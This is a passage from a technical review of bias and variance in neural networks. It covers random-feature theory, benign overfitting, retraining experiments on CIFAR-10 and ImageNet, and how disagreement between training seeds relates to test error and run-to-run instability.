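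Yang and colleagues call the fall in variance the main mystery and conjecture that the ridge penalty causes it. At least in this limit, the variance falls without a penalty, because two random first layers differ most in which directions they cover when each covers half of them, and cannot differ when both cover all of them. This variance peak also differs from the one in double descent, which occurs where the width equals the sample size. Here the sample is always far larger than the width, and the total error has no peak.

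The theorem therefore provides no evidence about how strongly wide networks depend on their training samples. The variance it describes could be removed entirely by averaging over first layers, but not reduced by adding data. The paper also plots bias and variance for finite samples, with n/d between 0.15 and 1.5. The training sample does contribute to the variance there, but the theorem does not cover those curves. Lin and Dobriban analysed a related model in which n and d grow in proportion and the first layer is orthogonal. They proved that, with the best ridge penalty at each size, the variance rises and then falls in a broad range of settings. With a small penalty that stays the same at every size, double descent can return.

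### When fitting noise does little harm

Lavie and colleagues describe three outcomes of interpolation, which correspond to how the variance caused by label noise at new inputs behaves as the sample grows. In benign overfitting, this variance goes to zero and the predictions retain the signal. In tempered overfitting, it approaches a positive constant, and in catastrophic overfitting, it grows without limit.

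When linear regression has p input coordinates of equal variance and n training examples, its overfitting can be tempered or catastrophic. With p = 2n, the variance from label noise approaches σ², not zero, as the sample grows. With p = n, it grows without bound. This is the peak of double descent, where Lavie and colleagues also place catastrophic overfitting. Raising p/n far above 1 drives the noise variance towards zero, but the sample then spans a vanishing share of the input directions, so the model loses the signal as well.

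Benign overfitting requires inputs whose variance differs across directions. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, with 10 strong input coordinates of variance 1 and 100,000 weak coordinates of variance 0.0001, and only the strong coordinates affect the signal. The weak parts of two different examples are almost orthogonal, so the model can fit the noise in each label with weights along the weak part of that example. These weights have little effect on predictions at new inputs, whose weak parts are almost orthogonal to those of the training examples. The fitted noise adds about σ² times the number of examples divided by the number of weak coordinates, or 0.01σ², to the variance at new inputs, where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

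For the strong coordinates, the weak ones act like a ridge penalty of about 10 (100,000 × 0.0001). With 1,000 examples, this penalty shrinks the signal by only about 1%. Estimating the 10 strong weights adds roughly another 10σ²/1,000 = 0.01σ² of variance. If σ² = 1, the training error is 0 and the test error is about 1.02, of which 1 is irreducible noise. The gap between training and test error is therefore about 1.02, even though fitting every noisy label does little harm to the model's predictions.

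Lavie and colleagues give a similar example with polynomials. They fitted noisy samples of smooth curves with Legendre polynomials, whose high-degree terms need larger coefficients to have the same effect. Gradient descent starting from zero therefore fits as much as possible with low-degree terms and uses high-degree terms mainly to fit the leftover noise. Any large number of polynomials past the interpolation threshold worked well, but below the threshold the number had to be tuned carefully.

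### Theories that let the features change

Theorists have since done similar calculations for diffusion models, which generate images, and for training that makes several passes over the same data. Other recent work relaxes the assumption that the features never change.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, update all the layers of an infinitely wide deep linear network with one gradient step, then run ridge regression on the resulting features. The step multiplies the ordinary ridge predictor by a constant c, which is at least 1. As in the earlier shrinkage example, where the sample mean was multiplied by a factor, this multiplies the variance by c². With a small ridge penalty, the step lowers the bias and raises the variance. If there is no penalty, c is 1 and the predictor stays the same.

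Whether the exchange helps depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin assume normally distributed inputs with extra variance in one direction. Without that extra variance, or if the labels don't depend on that direction, no settings beat the best ordinary ridge regression. With one example for every five input dimensions and 11 times as much variance in the special direction as in each of the others, their formula guarantees an improvement if the squared true weight on that direction is between about 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance. Infinite width removes any dependence on the initial weights, so all the variance in this model comes from the sample, the reverse of the limit that Yang and colleagues studied.

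*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) applies the bias-variance decomposition to a student model that learns from a teacher's predictions. The variance measures how much the student's predictions vary across draws of the teacher's random features. Averaging many students of one teacher cannot remove this variance, just as averaging models trained on the same sample with different seeds cannot remove the variance due to that sample.

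In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) aim to cover any network trained by gradient descent. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. They follow this kernel as it changes during training. For squared loss, they split the test error into a bias term and a term for label noise, and prove that noise has no effect on test predictions if it lies in directions where training never reduced the loss. They describe benign overfitting as noise in these directions.

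The identity is exact, but I don't think it explains benign overfitting when the training error is zero. Fitting the noise in a direction reduces the loss there, so the guarantee no longer applies to that direction. In the example with 100,000 weak coordinates, the model fits all the noise, but this adds little test error because new inputs barely overlap with the directions that store the noise. The noise term is also not quite a variance in the sense used here, because the kernel's path through training depends on the noisy labels. The bias term therefore changes with the noise too, and the two terms need not average out separately.

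### Where trained networks depart from the models

Most of these results assume normally distributed inputs, a linear true relation and features that don't change during training. The linear relation is the least restrictive of these assumptions, because Adlam and Pennington show that when n and d grow in proportion, the nonlinear part of a more general target has exactly the same effect as label noise in their model. Fixed features are more restrictive, because they correspond to "lazy" training, in which a network's weights barely move from their initial values, whereas networks in practice often learn new features.

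d'Ascoli and colleagues tested how far their conclusions carry over by training five-layer networks on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, with ten numbers summarising each image and two classes. They could make training more or less lazy by rescaling the network's output. Close to the lazy regime, the test error of an ensemble of 20 networks stayed roughly flat as width increased past the threshold, as the random-feature model predicts. With less lazy training, the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. Since ensembling had already removed most of the variance from initialisation, something else was getting worse in the wider networks, and frozen-feature theory has no term for it. The paper suggests that the narrower networks benefited from learning features.

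Atanasov and colleagues compared finite networks with the theory of infinitely wide ones, using the grid of 20 samples and 20 initialisations described earlier. On small samples, lazy networks of width 1,000 matched the theory. On larger samples they did worse than the theory predicts, and most of the variance came from initialisation. The crossover came at a sample size n that grew only as the square root of the width. A rough calculation explains this. For their polynomial tasks, the error of the infinitely wide network falls as 1/n², while the variance from initialisation is proportional to 1/width, so the two become comparable when n is proportional to the square root of the width.

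Networks that learned features had less variance from initialisation, reached the crossover at larger sample sizes, and had lower error than the infinitely wide lazy network for a range of sample sizes. Frozen-feature theory can therefore overestimate the effect of the seed in networks that learn features. Atanasov and colleagues also found that kernel regression with the tangent kernel measured at the end of training closely reproduced the network's test error. A fixed-feature model can describe a trained network well, but only if it uses the features the network learned during training.

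## Experiments that retrain image classifiers on different samples

Most solvable models keep a network's features fixed, so they can't show how much a fully trained network depends on its sample. Retraining real networks avoids that assumption, but it gives estimates rather than exact formulas, based on a limited number of networks and usually a single dataset. Interpreting the results requires knowing how each study drew its samples.

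### The networks of 1992

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat measured bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer of at most 24 units. In their first task, which was artificial, each input was a point in a rectangle, labelled by whether it lay above or below a sine curve. They trained networks on 100 independent samples of 100 points each and compared the average prediction with the true mean label, which they knew exactly. A network with 15 hidden units had the lowest error. In another version of the task, they shifted each point at random before labelling it, which made the labels near the curve ambiguous. On this version, a network with one hidden unit had the lowest error. With five hidden units, the variance on the ambiguous task was about 0.13 and the squared bias about 0.05.

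They also used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, and made the task harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. They kept 600 digits for testing and, for each number of hidden units, usually drew 50 training samples of 200 digits from the other 600. With four hidden units, the test error was lowest after about 100 steps of gradient descent. Further training kept lowering the training error and the bias, but the variance rose by more than the bias fell. A network trained past that point was overfitting by the direct check described earlier, since stopping sooner would have lowered its test error.

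When comparing widths on the digits, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat chose the number of training steps separately for each width to minimise test error. They reported that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", but noted a dip in variance in the largest networks, which they attributed to incomplete convergence and perhaps to stopping early. Neal later pointed out that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of their curve for the digits. It also falls between about 7 and 15 hidden units on the artificial task with unambiguous labels. The clearest support for the 1992 claim therefore comes from the artificial task with ambiguous labels.

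Variance fell over the last two-thirds of the digits curve, which begin at about 8 hidden units if the curve ends at 24. A network with 8 hidden units had 2,146 weights, slightly more than the 2,000 target values in a training sample (ten outputs for each of 200 digits). Variance therefore started to fall near the width at which a network could first be expected to fit its sample exactly. This may be a coincidence, because these networks stopped training well before they could do so. Because of the stopping rule, training time also changed with width, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of either.

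### Wide networks with one hidden layer

Neal and colleagues repeated the measurement with much wider networks, up to 10,000 hidden units on one task. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on 100 MNIST digits, and on 80 noisy points from a sine curve. For each width, they drew 50 bootstrap resamples of the training data and trained a network on each. They used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout or data augmentation, and generally kept training long after the networks had classified every training example correctly.

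Bias and total variance both fell as the networks got wider on all five tasks. On the full image datasets, stopping training early did not change the trend. On the sine curve, Neal and colleagues plotted 100 learned functions on top of each other, and the functions were much more alike at widths of 1,000 and 10,000 than at 15.

The result for 100 digits depends more on how the step size is chosen. Neal and colleagues tuned the step size of gradient descent separately for each width on a validation set. When they instead used a step size of 0.01 for every width, they got a U-shaped curve, and bias no longer fell steadily. They argue that tuning makes the comparison fairer because a fixed step size suits some widths better than others. That is reasonable, but tuning also favours settings with low test error, and therefore often with low variance. This objection doesn't apply to the full datasets,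 where they used one step size for all widths and still found falling variance. The trend on 100 digits also held when they switched to gradient descent on the whole sample at once, and to LBFGS, which uses information about the curvature of the loss.

They trained networks with 10 seeds on each of 10 resamples to separate the sources of variance. Their "variance due to sampling" is the data variance V_D, and their "variance due to optimization" is V_R + V_DR, the seed variance plus the interaction. The sampling part rose slowly with width and then levelled off. The optimization part was large in narrow networks and shrank once the networks had more parameters than they needed to fit the data. Total variance fell with width because the optimization part shrank by more than the sampling part grew.

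This partly supports the 1992 claim. Geman and colleagues were concerned with how strongly a flexible learner depends on its training sample, and V_D did rise with width. But it then stopped rising, whereas their argument suggested that this dependence would keep growing with flexibility.

As described earlier, averaging over ten seeds leaves a tenth of V_R + V_DR in the estimate of V_D. Narrow networks have more of this seed-driven variance, so their estimates are inflated more, and the rise in V_D with width looks smaller than it was. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

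| Network | True V_D | V_R + V_DR | Measured sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.0 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Wide | 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 |

The measured term is the same for both networks even though the true data variance is 50% higher in the wide network. Correcting the error would therefore strengthen the finding that V_D rises with width.

When the seed stays fixed, V_D + V_DR measures how much a single network depends on its sample. Neither term alone measures this, because the interaction, V_DR, is part of the optimisation term. If V_DR shrank with width faster than V_D grew, a single wide network would depend less on its sample than a single narrow one, even though an ensemble of wide networks would depend on it more than an ensemble of narrow ones.

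### ResNets trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance in ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers. They varied the network's width, which is the number of filters (learned pattern detectors) in each layer. They used from 2 to 64 filters in the first group of layers, where 16 is standard, and scaled the other layers in proportion. They trained the networks with squared loss, so the ordinary decomposition applied.

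In one experiment, researchers split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two random halves, trained a network on each half, and estimated the variance as half the squared difference between the two networks' predictions. They did this for three random splits, so they trained six networks for each network width. They then subtracted the variance from the test error to get the bias.

Bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. The variance was small relative to the bias, so test error fell throughout. Yang and colleagues point out that the plots of Neal and colleagues show the same rise and fall in variance, which the earlier paper had not highlighted. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their summaries suggest, since variance falls with width only beyond the peak.

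The hump also appeared on CIFAR-100, with two other convolutional architectures, and with one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Reducing the sample to 10,000 or 2,500 images raised both bias and variance, and stronger weight decay lowered the variance. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) used a similar design with five separate subsets of 10,000 CIFAR images and also found that bias fell as the networks gained parameters.

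A falling bias and a variance that rises and then falls can add up to test error curves of very different shapes. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows the same bias with the variance multiplied by 4 or by 10.

| Width | Squared bias | Variance | Test error | With 4× variance | With 10× variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
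| 3 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

With the original variance, the test error falls throughout. With four times the variance, it falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. With ten times the variance, it rises and then falls.

Yang and colleagues observed all three shapes. To get double descent, they gave each training label a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a random class. The noisy labels raised the variance enough for its peak to appear in the test error, which helps explain why double descent is hard to reproduce on clean image datasets. When they trained with cross-entropy loss on 10,000 images, the test loss rose and then fell as width increased, so variance determined its shape even without added noise. This result is more convincing because their cross-entropy estimator understates the variance, as explained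 earlier.

Yang and colleagues write each prediction as a function of the training sample alone, and don't state whether the two networks in a pair also had different seeds. The measured variance is V_D + V_R + V_DR if the seeds differed, and V_D + V_DR if they were the same. Different seeds seem more likely, because the theorem in the same paper averages over random first layers as well as samples. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) also cite the experiments in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* when they define variance over initialisation, the order of the data and the sample. Chong You is an author of both papers.

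Neal and colleagues attributed the fall in variance in their networks to the part caused by the random seed. If the paired ResNets had different seeds, their variance could have fallen for the same reason, even if the part caused by the training data levelled off or kept rising.

### Depth and corrupted images

Adding layers had a different effect from adding filters. Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, all built from the same type of block. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance, but the differences in variance were only about 0.01, so the test error usually fell. At large widths, the 50-layer network had slightly higher bias than the others, which the researchers attribute to difficulty training it.

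Neal and colleagues also found that variance rose with depth, but they had trouble isolating the effect of depth. Plain networks with more than 20 layers were very slow to train, and their bias did not fall steadily with depth. Adding shortcuts between layers helped only partly. The cleanest results came from an initialisation that keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the network. With it, bias fell and variance rose slowly, and going from 25 to 200 layers raised the test error by only about 0.1%.

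But Chen and colleagues found that variance rose and then fell across a series of eight ResNets ordered by size. The five smallest networks had 8 layers and differed in width, while the three largest had the standard width and 20, 56 or 110 layers. If variance was still falling at the end of the series, it fell as depth increased. One possible reason is that the extra layers let these fairly narrow networks fit their training samples more easily, but the experiment doesn't test this. The effect of depth on variance is therefore less certain than the effect of width.

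Yang and colleagues also tested the ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Both bias and variance were higher than on the clean images, but most of the added error was bias. Networks trained on different halves of the data largely made the same errors on corrupted images, so averaging their predictions would have removed little of the added error. Deeper networks again had lower bias and higher variance, and did better overall on the corrupted images.

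### What the estimators miss

The studies drew their training samples in different ways:

| Study | Training samples | Distinct examples in each | Networks per width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geman and colleagues, digits | Random subsets of 600 digits | 200 | Usually 50 |
| Neal and colleagues | Bootstrap resamples | About 63% of the dataset | 50 |
| Yang and colleagues, main experiment | Separate halves, three splits | 25,000 | 6 |

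A bootstrap resample draws n examples with replacement from a dataset of n, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given example never appears is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, for large n. A resample therefore contains about 63% of the dataset's examples. Any two resamples overlap, since each contains about 63% of the examples in the other.

Samples drawn from one dataset can overlap, which can make the variance estimate much too low. Suppose a learner predicts the average label of the distinct examples in its sample. If each sample is a random subset containing a fraction φ of the dataset, half the squared difference between two predictions averages 1 − φ times the true variance at that sample size. For the digit samples of Geman and colleagues, φ is 1/3, so the estimate would be 67% of the true variance. For bootstrap resamples, φ is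 0.63, so the estimate would be 37%.

The bootstrap variance of an ordinary mean, which counts every repeat, almost exactly equals the true variance at the full sample size, because the repeats add variation that makes up for the shared examples. Networks that interpolate are probably closer to the learner that ignores repeats, since they fit an image exactly whether it appears once or three times. Gupta and colleagues found an error in the same direction as that learner's when they compared bootstrap estimates with estimates from separate CIFAR-10 samples.

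The missing variance counts as bias, as it does in experiments with a single training sample. The trend with width still holds if a similar fraction of the variance is missing at every width, but nobody can check this from the resamples alone.

Separate halves avoid the problem, but the resulting estimates of bias and variance are for samples of only 25,000 images. A network trained on all 50,000 would probably have lower bias and variance, and its variance might peak at a different width. Six networks per width also seems very few, although averaging over 10,000 test images helps reduce random error. Yang and colleagues checked this error by repeating the measurement on two separate parts of the data. The results differed by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance, averaged over widths. This check can't detect an effect of sample size, because both parts were the same size.

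All three studies treated the recorded labels of real images as the true mean labels. These labels are one-hot, meaning they give probability 1 to the recorded class and 0 to the others. If people would call an image a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, its noise under squared loss is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42. With only one recorded label per image, this noise becomes part of the measured bias. Noise doesn't depend on the network, so it can't create a trend with network width, but it makes the bias look larger relative to the variance.

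Larger datasets could be divided into separate training samples, but recent work still uses the bootstrap. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes 20 ResNet-50s, each trained with its own seed on its own resample of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the bootstrap draws with replacement, each resample contained only about 810,000 different photographs. The seed and the resample always changed together, so comparing the networks cannot separate the variance due to the seed from the variance due to the resample.

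### Bias and variance of individual images

The averages so far could hide large differences between images. Chen and colleagues calculated squared bias and variance separately for each test image. They found that the two were nearly equal on images that the networks classified correctly, so the ones with more bias also had more variance. On misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance.

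They measured the relationship by regressing the logarithm of the variance on the logarithm of the squared bias:

| Dataset | Network | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.897 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 0.882 | 0.979 |

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the regression explains. A slope of 0.9 means that an image with ten times the squared bias has about eight times the variance. The ImageNet result came from 20 networks, each with its own initial weights and bootstrap resample. The pattern was stronger in large networks and absent in the smallest ResNet-8. It hardly changed when only the seed varied.

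This relationship arises partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Networks can assign different probabilities to the true class only if their average is below 1, so an image with no bias has no variance either. Ambiguous images may strengthen the relationship, because their label noise counts as bias and they probably also make networks disagree.

Neither fact explains why the two quantities are so close. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images to which it assigns a 70% chance of being a cat really are cats. Let q be one network's probability for a class and m the average of q over networks. If m is calibrated, the squared bias averages m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m² = m(1 − m) over the images with that value of m. The variance is E[q²] − m², so

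squared bias − variance = m − E[q²] = E[q(1 − q)]

The difference is zero if every network is completely certain, so that q is always 0 or 1.

This equality holds on average, but it needn't hold for single images. Suppose 70% of networks are certain an image is a cat and 30% are certain it is a dog. Summed over both classes, the variance is 0.42. The squared bias is 0.18 if the image is a cat and 0.98 if it is a dog. If 70% of such images are cats, the average squared bias is 0.42, equal to the variance. But on the cats, which most networks classify correctly, the squared bias is less than half the variance. The calibration argument therefore doesn't explain the near-equality on correctly classified images.

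A simpler mechanism would fit that pattern better. Suppose again that there are two classes, and that half of the networks give the true class a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0.8. The squared bias and the variance are both 0.02. On an easier image, where the probabilities are 1 and 0.98, both are 0.0002. If every network's error is smaller by a similar factor on easier images, bias and variance shrink together. Chen and colleagues also analyse a model in which an image's features scatter randomly around a typical position for its class, and it gives an approximate relationship of this kind.

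The title of their paper contrasts this alignment with the bias-variance trade-off, but the two involve different comparisons. The trade-off describes how average bias and variance change when someone changes the learning algorithm, while the alignment compares different images under the same algorithm. Smoothing the predictions could raise bias and lower variance on every image, and the images with higher bias could still have higher variance than the others.

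The alignment also depends on the loss. When Chen and colleagues decomposed the cross-entropy of the same ImageNet networks, bias and variance no longer aligned well. They suggest using the squared-loss result to estimate test error without labels, from the disagreement between networks. This would work best on correctly classified images, but identifying them requires labels. On misclassified images, the estimate would be too low.

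### What these results imply about the gap

Most of the wide networks in these experiments fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the gap between their training and test error was nearly as large as the test error. For wide ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, the variance was small relative to the measured bias, so removing all of the variance would have left most of the gap. By the earlier reasoning, a large gap is weak evidence of overfitting in these networks.

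This conclusion holds whether or not the paired networks shared a seed. The part of the variance that involves the sample is V_D + V_DR. Yang and colleagues measured exactly this quantity if the seeds were the same, and an amount at least as large if they differed. The treatment of label noise is a more serious limitation, because the measured bias includes error that no network could avoid. Without an estimate of the noise, the share of the avoidable error that comes from variance is unknown.

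The conclusion is also limited to squared error and doesn't directly cover the error rate. A network that misclassifies an image gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so its squared error there is at least 0.25. Neal and colleagues use this to prove that the error rate is at most four times the expected squared error. But we can't work out from this upper limit how many mistakes removing the variance would prevent.

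Variance explains more of the test error in other cases. With noisy labels, widening a ResNet towards the variance peak raised its test error, and widening it further lowered the error. The wider networks could fit the noisy labels at least as well as those at the peak, so close fitting alone cannot explain why the error was highest there. In the four-unit network of Geman and colleagues, by contrast, the extra error came from training for too long, and stopping earlier would have removed it.

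A network with low variance can still have too little data. Yang and colleagues found higher bias when they trained on 10,000 or 2,500 images instead of 25,000, so a sample larger than 25,000 would probably reduce bias further.

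## Experiments that change only the random seed

Most people don't have enough data to retrain a network on new samples, but they can retrain it on the same sample with a new seed, which takes only computing time. By the pairwise recipe, this experiment measures V_R + V_DR, while a single network's dependence on its sample is V_D + V_DR. Both include the interaction variance V_DR, so how much we can learn about the sample's effect by changing only the seed depends on how large V_DR is.

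### How often two trained networks disagree

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of identical classifiers on disjoint samples from the same dataset and measured how often the two predicted the same class for a test image. The agreement rate was close to the test accuracy of a single classifier. This held for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at several sample sizes, and approximately for kernel methods and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks.

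The disagreement rate does not have to equal the test error. Two networks that each misclassify 20% of test images would never disagree if they made identical mistakes, and would disagree on 40% of the images if they never misclassified the same one. In the experiments, the disagreement rate was near the middle of this range, close to the test error.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data. The two disagreed only slightly less often than networks trained on separate data. Across ResNet-18s with different widths, learning rates and other settings, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, compared with 0.9 to 1 times when the training data were separate.

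The most detailed comparison used groups of 100 ResNet-18s, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differed between networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training sample only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training sample and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

A disagreement rate is also a variance. If each predicted class is written as a list of zeros with a 1 in the place of that class, the squared distance between two predictions is 2 when the classes differ and 0 when they match. The variance is half the average squared distance, so it equals the disagreement rate. The squared distance from a prediction to the label is also 2 when the prediction is wrong, so the expected squared error is twice the error rate. When disagreement equals test error, variance therefore makes up half of the expected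 squared error, and squared bias and noise make up the other half.

### Why disagreement tracks test error

The match between disagreement and error held only on average across images. Networks disagreed more often than they erred on some images and less often on others. This contradicts a simple explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal considered, in which every network classifies the easy images correctly and guesses at random on the hard ones. In that case, a network would agree with the label on a hard image exactly as often as with another network, and the match would hold for each image.

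Jiang and colleagues explain the balance by calibration, which Chen and colleagues also used to explain why squared bias and variance are nearly equal. Suppose that a share q of the networks call an image a cat and the rest call it a dog. Two networks picked at random disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). If the networks are calibrated as a group, a share q of such images are cats, so the average error rate of the networks on these images is also 2q(1 − q). The disagreement rate and the error rate therefore match on average over all images.

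Jiang and colleagues also proved that test error and disagreement can't differ by more than a certain measure of calibration error. In the experiment above, when both the sample and the initial weights differed, this measure was 0.044 and the actual difference was 0.012. When only the initial weights differed, the measure was 0.098 and the difference was 0.030. Networks that share a sample probably agree too often because they share the mistakes that sample causes.

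Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a much shorter proof and objected that this definition of calibration is so strong that the result follows almost immediately. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and did not explain why groups of networks are calibrated.

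Kirsch and Gal then tested 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, both on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a test set that adds downsized ImageNet images. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship looks real, but the calibration measures don't fully explain it.

Disagreement between seeds can also badly underestimate the error rate when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Jiang and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on photographs and tested them on sketches. The networks misclassified 72% of the sketches but disagreed on only 25%. Most of their errors were shared, so comparing seeds could not have revealed them.

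### Stable accuracy, unstable predictions

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with the same data and different seeds. Their test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

To find out whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the test set in two. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Jordan estimates that accuracy on the whole population of images has a standard deviation of about 0.03 points across seeds.

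Networks can have nearly the same accuracy even when their predictions differ. Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 test images. Every network classifies 9,000 of the images correctly and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 1,000, independently of the other images and networks. The average accuracy is 95%. Two networks disagree on about 500 images, but each is right on about half of these, so their accuracies are close. The number of images a network classifies correctly has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼), or about 16, which is 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. With a million test images of the same mix, two networks would still disagree on about 5% of them, but the standard deviation of accuracy would fall to 0.016 points.

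Real networks behave much like this. Jordan picked two test images, one that 36.2% of the networks classified correctly and one that 60.7% did. If the errors were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Assuming independence also reproduced the overall spread in accuracy for fully trained networks, but not for networks trained for only four passes through the data. Those networks differed in real quality. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 points in the population.

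Jordan proved that calibration makes some spread on a finite test set unavoidable. With two classes, if a share q of the networks predicts a given class for an image, then whether a network is right about that image has variance q(1 − q). Calibration makes the error rate 2q(1 − q) on average, so the average variance per image is half the error rate. If true accuracy is the same for every run, the expected variance of test accuracy is therefore

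error rate / (2n)

for n test images. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points, as in the example. The formula closely predicted the spread in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

A small spread in accuracy across seeds is therefore not evidence of low variance, which here means variance in the predictions themselves. In some cases, the seed does change a network's quality. Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task and found a standard deviation of 2.2 points on the test set and an estimated 2.1 in the population. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.8 and 0.2. ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points on the population of ordinary photographs but 0.26 on sketches.

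Run-to-run variation matters for benchmarks because researchers often compare methods by small differences in accuracy. For most of CIFAR-10's history, less than one point separated the two best methods. The choice of test set also affects measured accuracy. For a network with 94.42% accuracy, results on different test sets of 10,000 images would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, compared with 0.15 from changing the seed. Changing the training sample adds further variation, which experiments that change only the seed don't measure.

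Researchers have also disagreed about which part of the seed matters most. Jordan notes that a 2021 study of benchmark variance by Bouthillier and colleagues found that the order of the data had a larger effect than the initial weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the data order did not change the disagreement between runs, while fixing the initial weights reduced it.

### Tiny changes are enough

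The question of which source matters most may have no general answer. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 14-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each:

| What differed between runs | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping | 10.7% |
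| Tiny numerical differences in the graphics-card software | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |

Varying all the sources of randomness together causes about as much disagreement as varying any one alone, because training amplifies almost any difference until it reaches the same size. In one pair of runs, the only initial difference was a change of less than a billionth in a single weight. The two accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, but by the end of training they were 90.0% and 90.12%. Despite their similar accuracies, networks that differ in this way still disagree on about a tenth of the test images.

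The same change to a linear classifier altered none of its test predictions, but adding one hidden layer made training unstable. Jordan replicated the result by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, this caused 5.14% disagreement, compared with 5.19% for different seeds. In short training runs, new seeds caused about 8.5% disagreement and the small change only 7.0% to 7.5%, so the choice of seed mattered somewhat more. It also mattered more on MNIST, where Summers and Dinneen found 0.30% disagreement from the smallest possible change and 0.56% from all sources of randomness together. Elsewhere, changing the seed mainly triggers instability that any other small change would also have triggered.

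It is less clear when training is this sensitive. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small perturbations reliably made identical runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, but that the effect faded rapidly as training went on. Jordan also found less disagreement when a weight was changed later. But Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before letting the random choices differ, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the choices had differed from the start.

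These results may be compatible. Kwok and colleagues applied small perturbations to otherwise identical runs, whereas Summers and Dinneen's runs kept receiving different random choices for the remaining 450 passes. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, which is a poor measure of how much the runs' predictions differ.

### What a seed-only comparison measures

Because a disagreement rate is a variance, the figures from Jiang and colleagues give rough estimates of all three variance terms, with the initial weights as the seed:

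V_D = 0.348 − 0.307 = 0.041

V_R = 0.348 − 0.354 = −0.006

V_DR = 0.307 + 0.354 − 0.348 = 0.313

The true V_R can't be negative, so it is presumably close to zero. The interaction makes up about 90% of the variance, which is what unstable training would produce. A particular set of initial weights has no consistent effect on a prediction, because training takes a different path on each new sample. Much of V_D + V_DR may likewise have little to do with what the sample contains, because swapping the sample changes the training run, and a far smaller change would also have altered many predictions.

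A seed-only comparison does not measure V_D, the consistent effect of the sample, because networks trained on the same sample share it. In these ResNets, V_D was only about 12% of the variance. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because 100 samples of 10,000 images from a dataset of 50,000 must overlap, which makes them more alike than independent samples would be.

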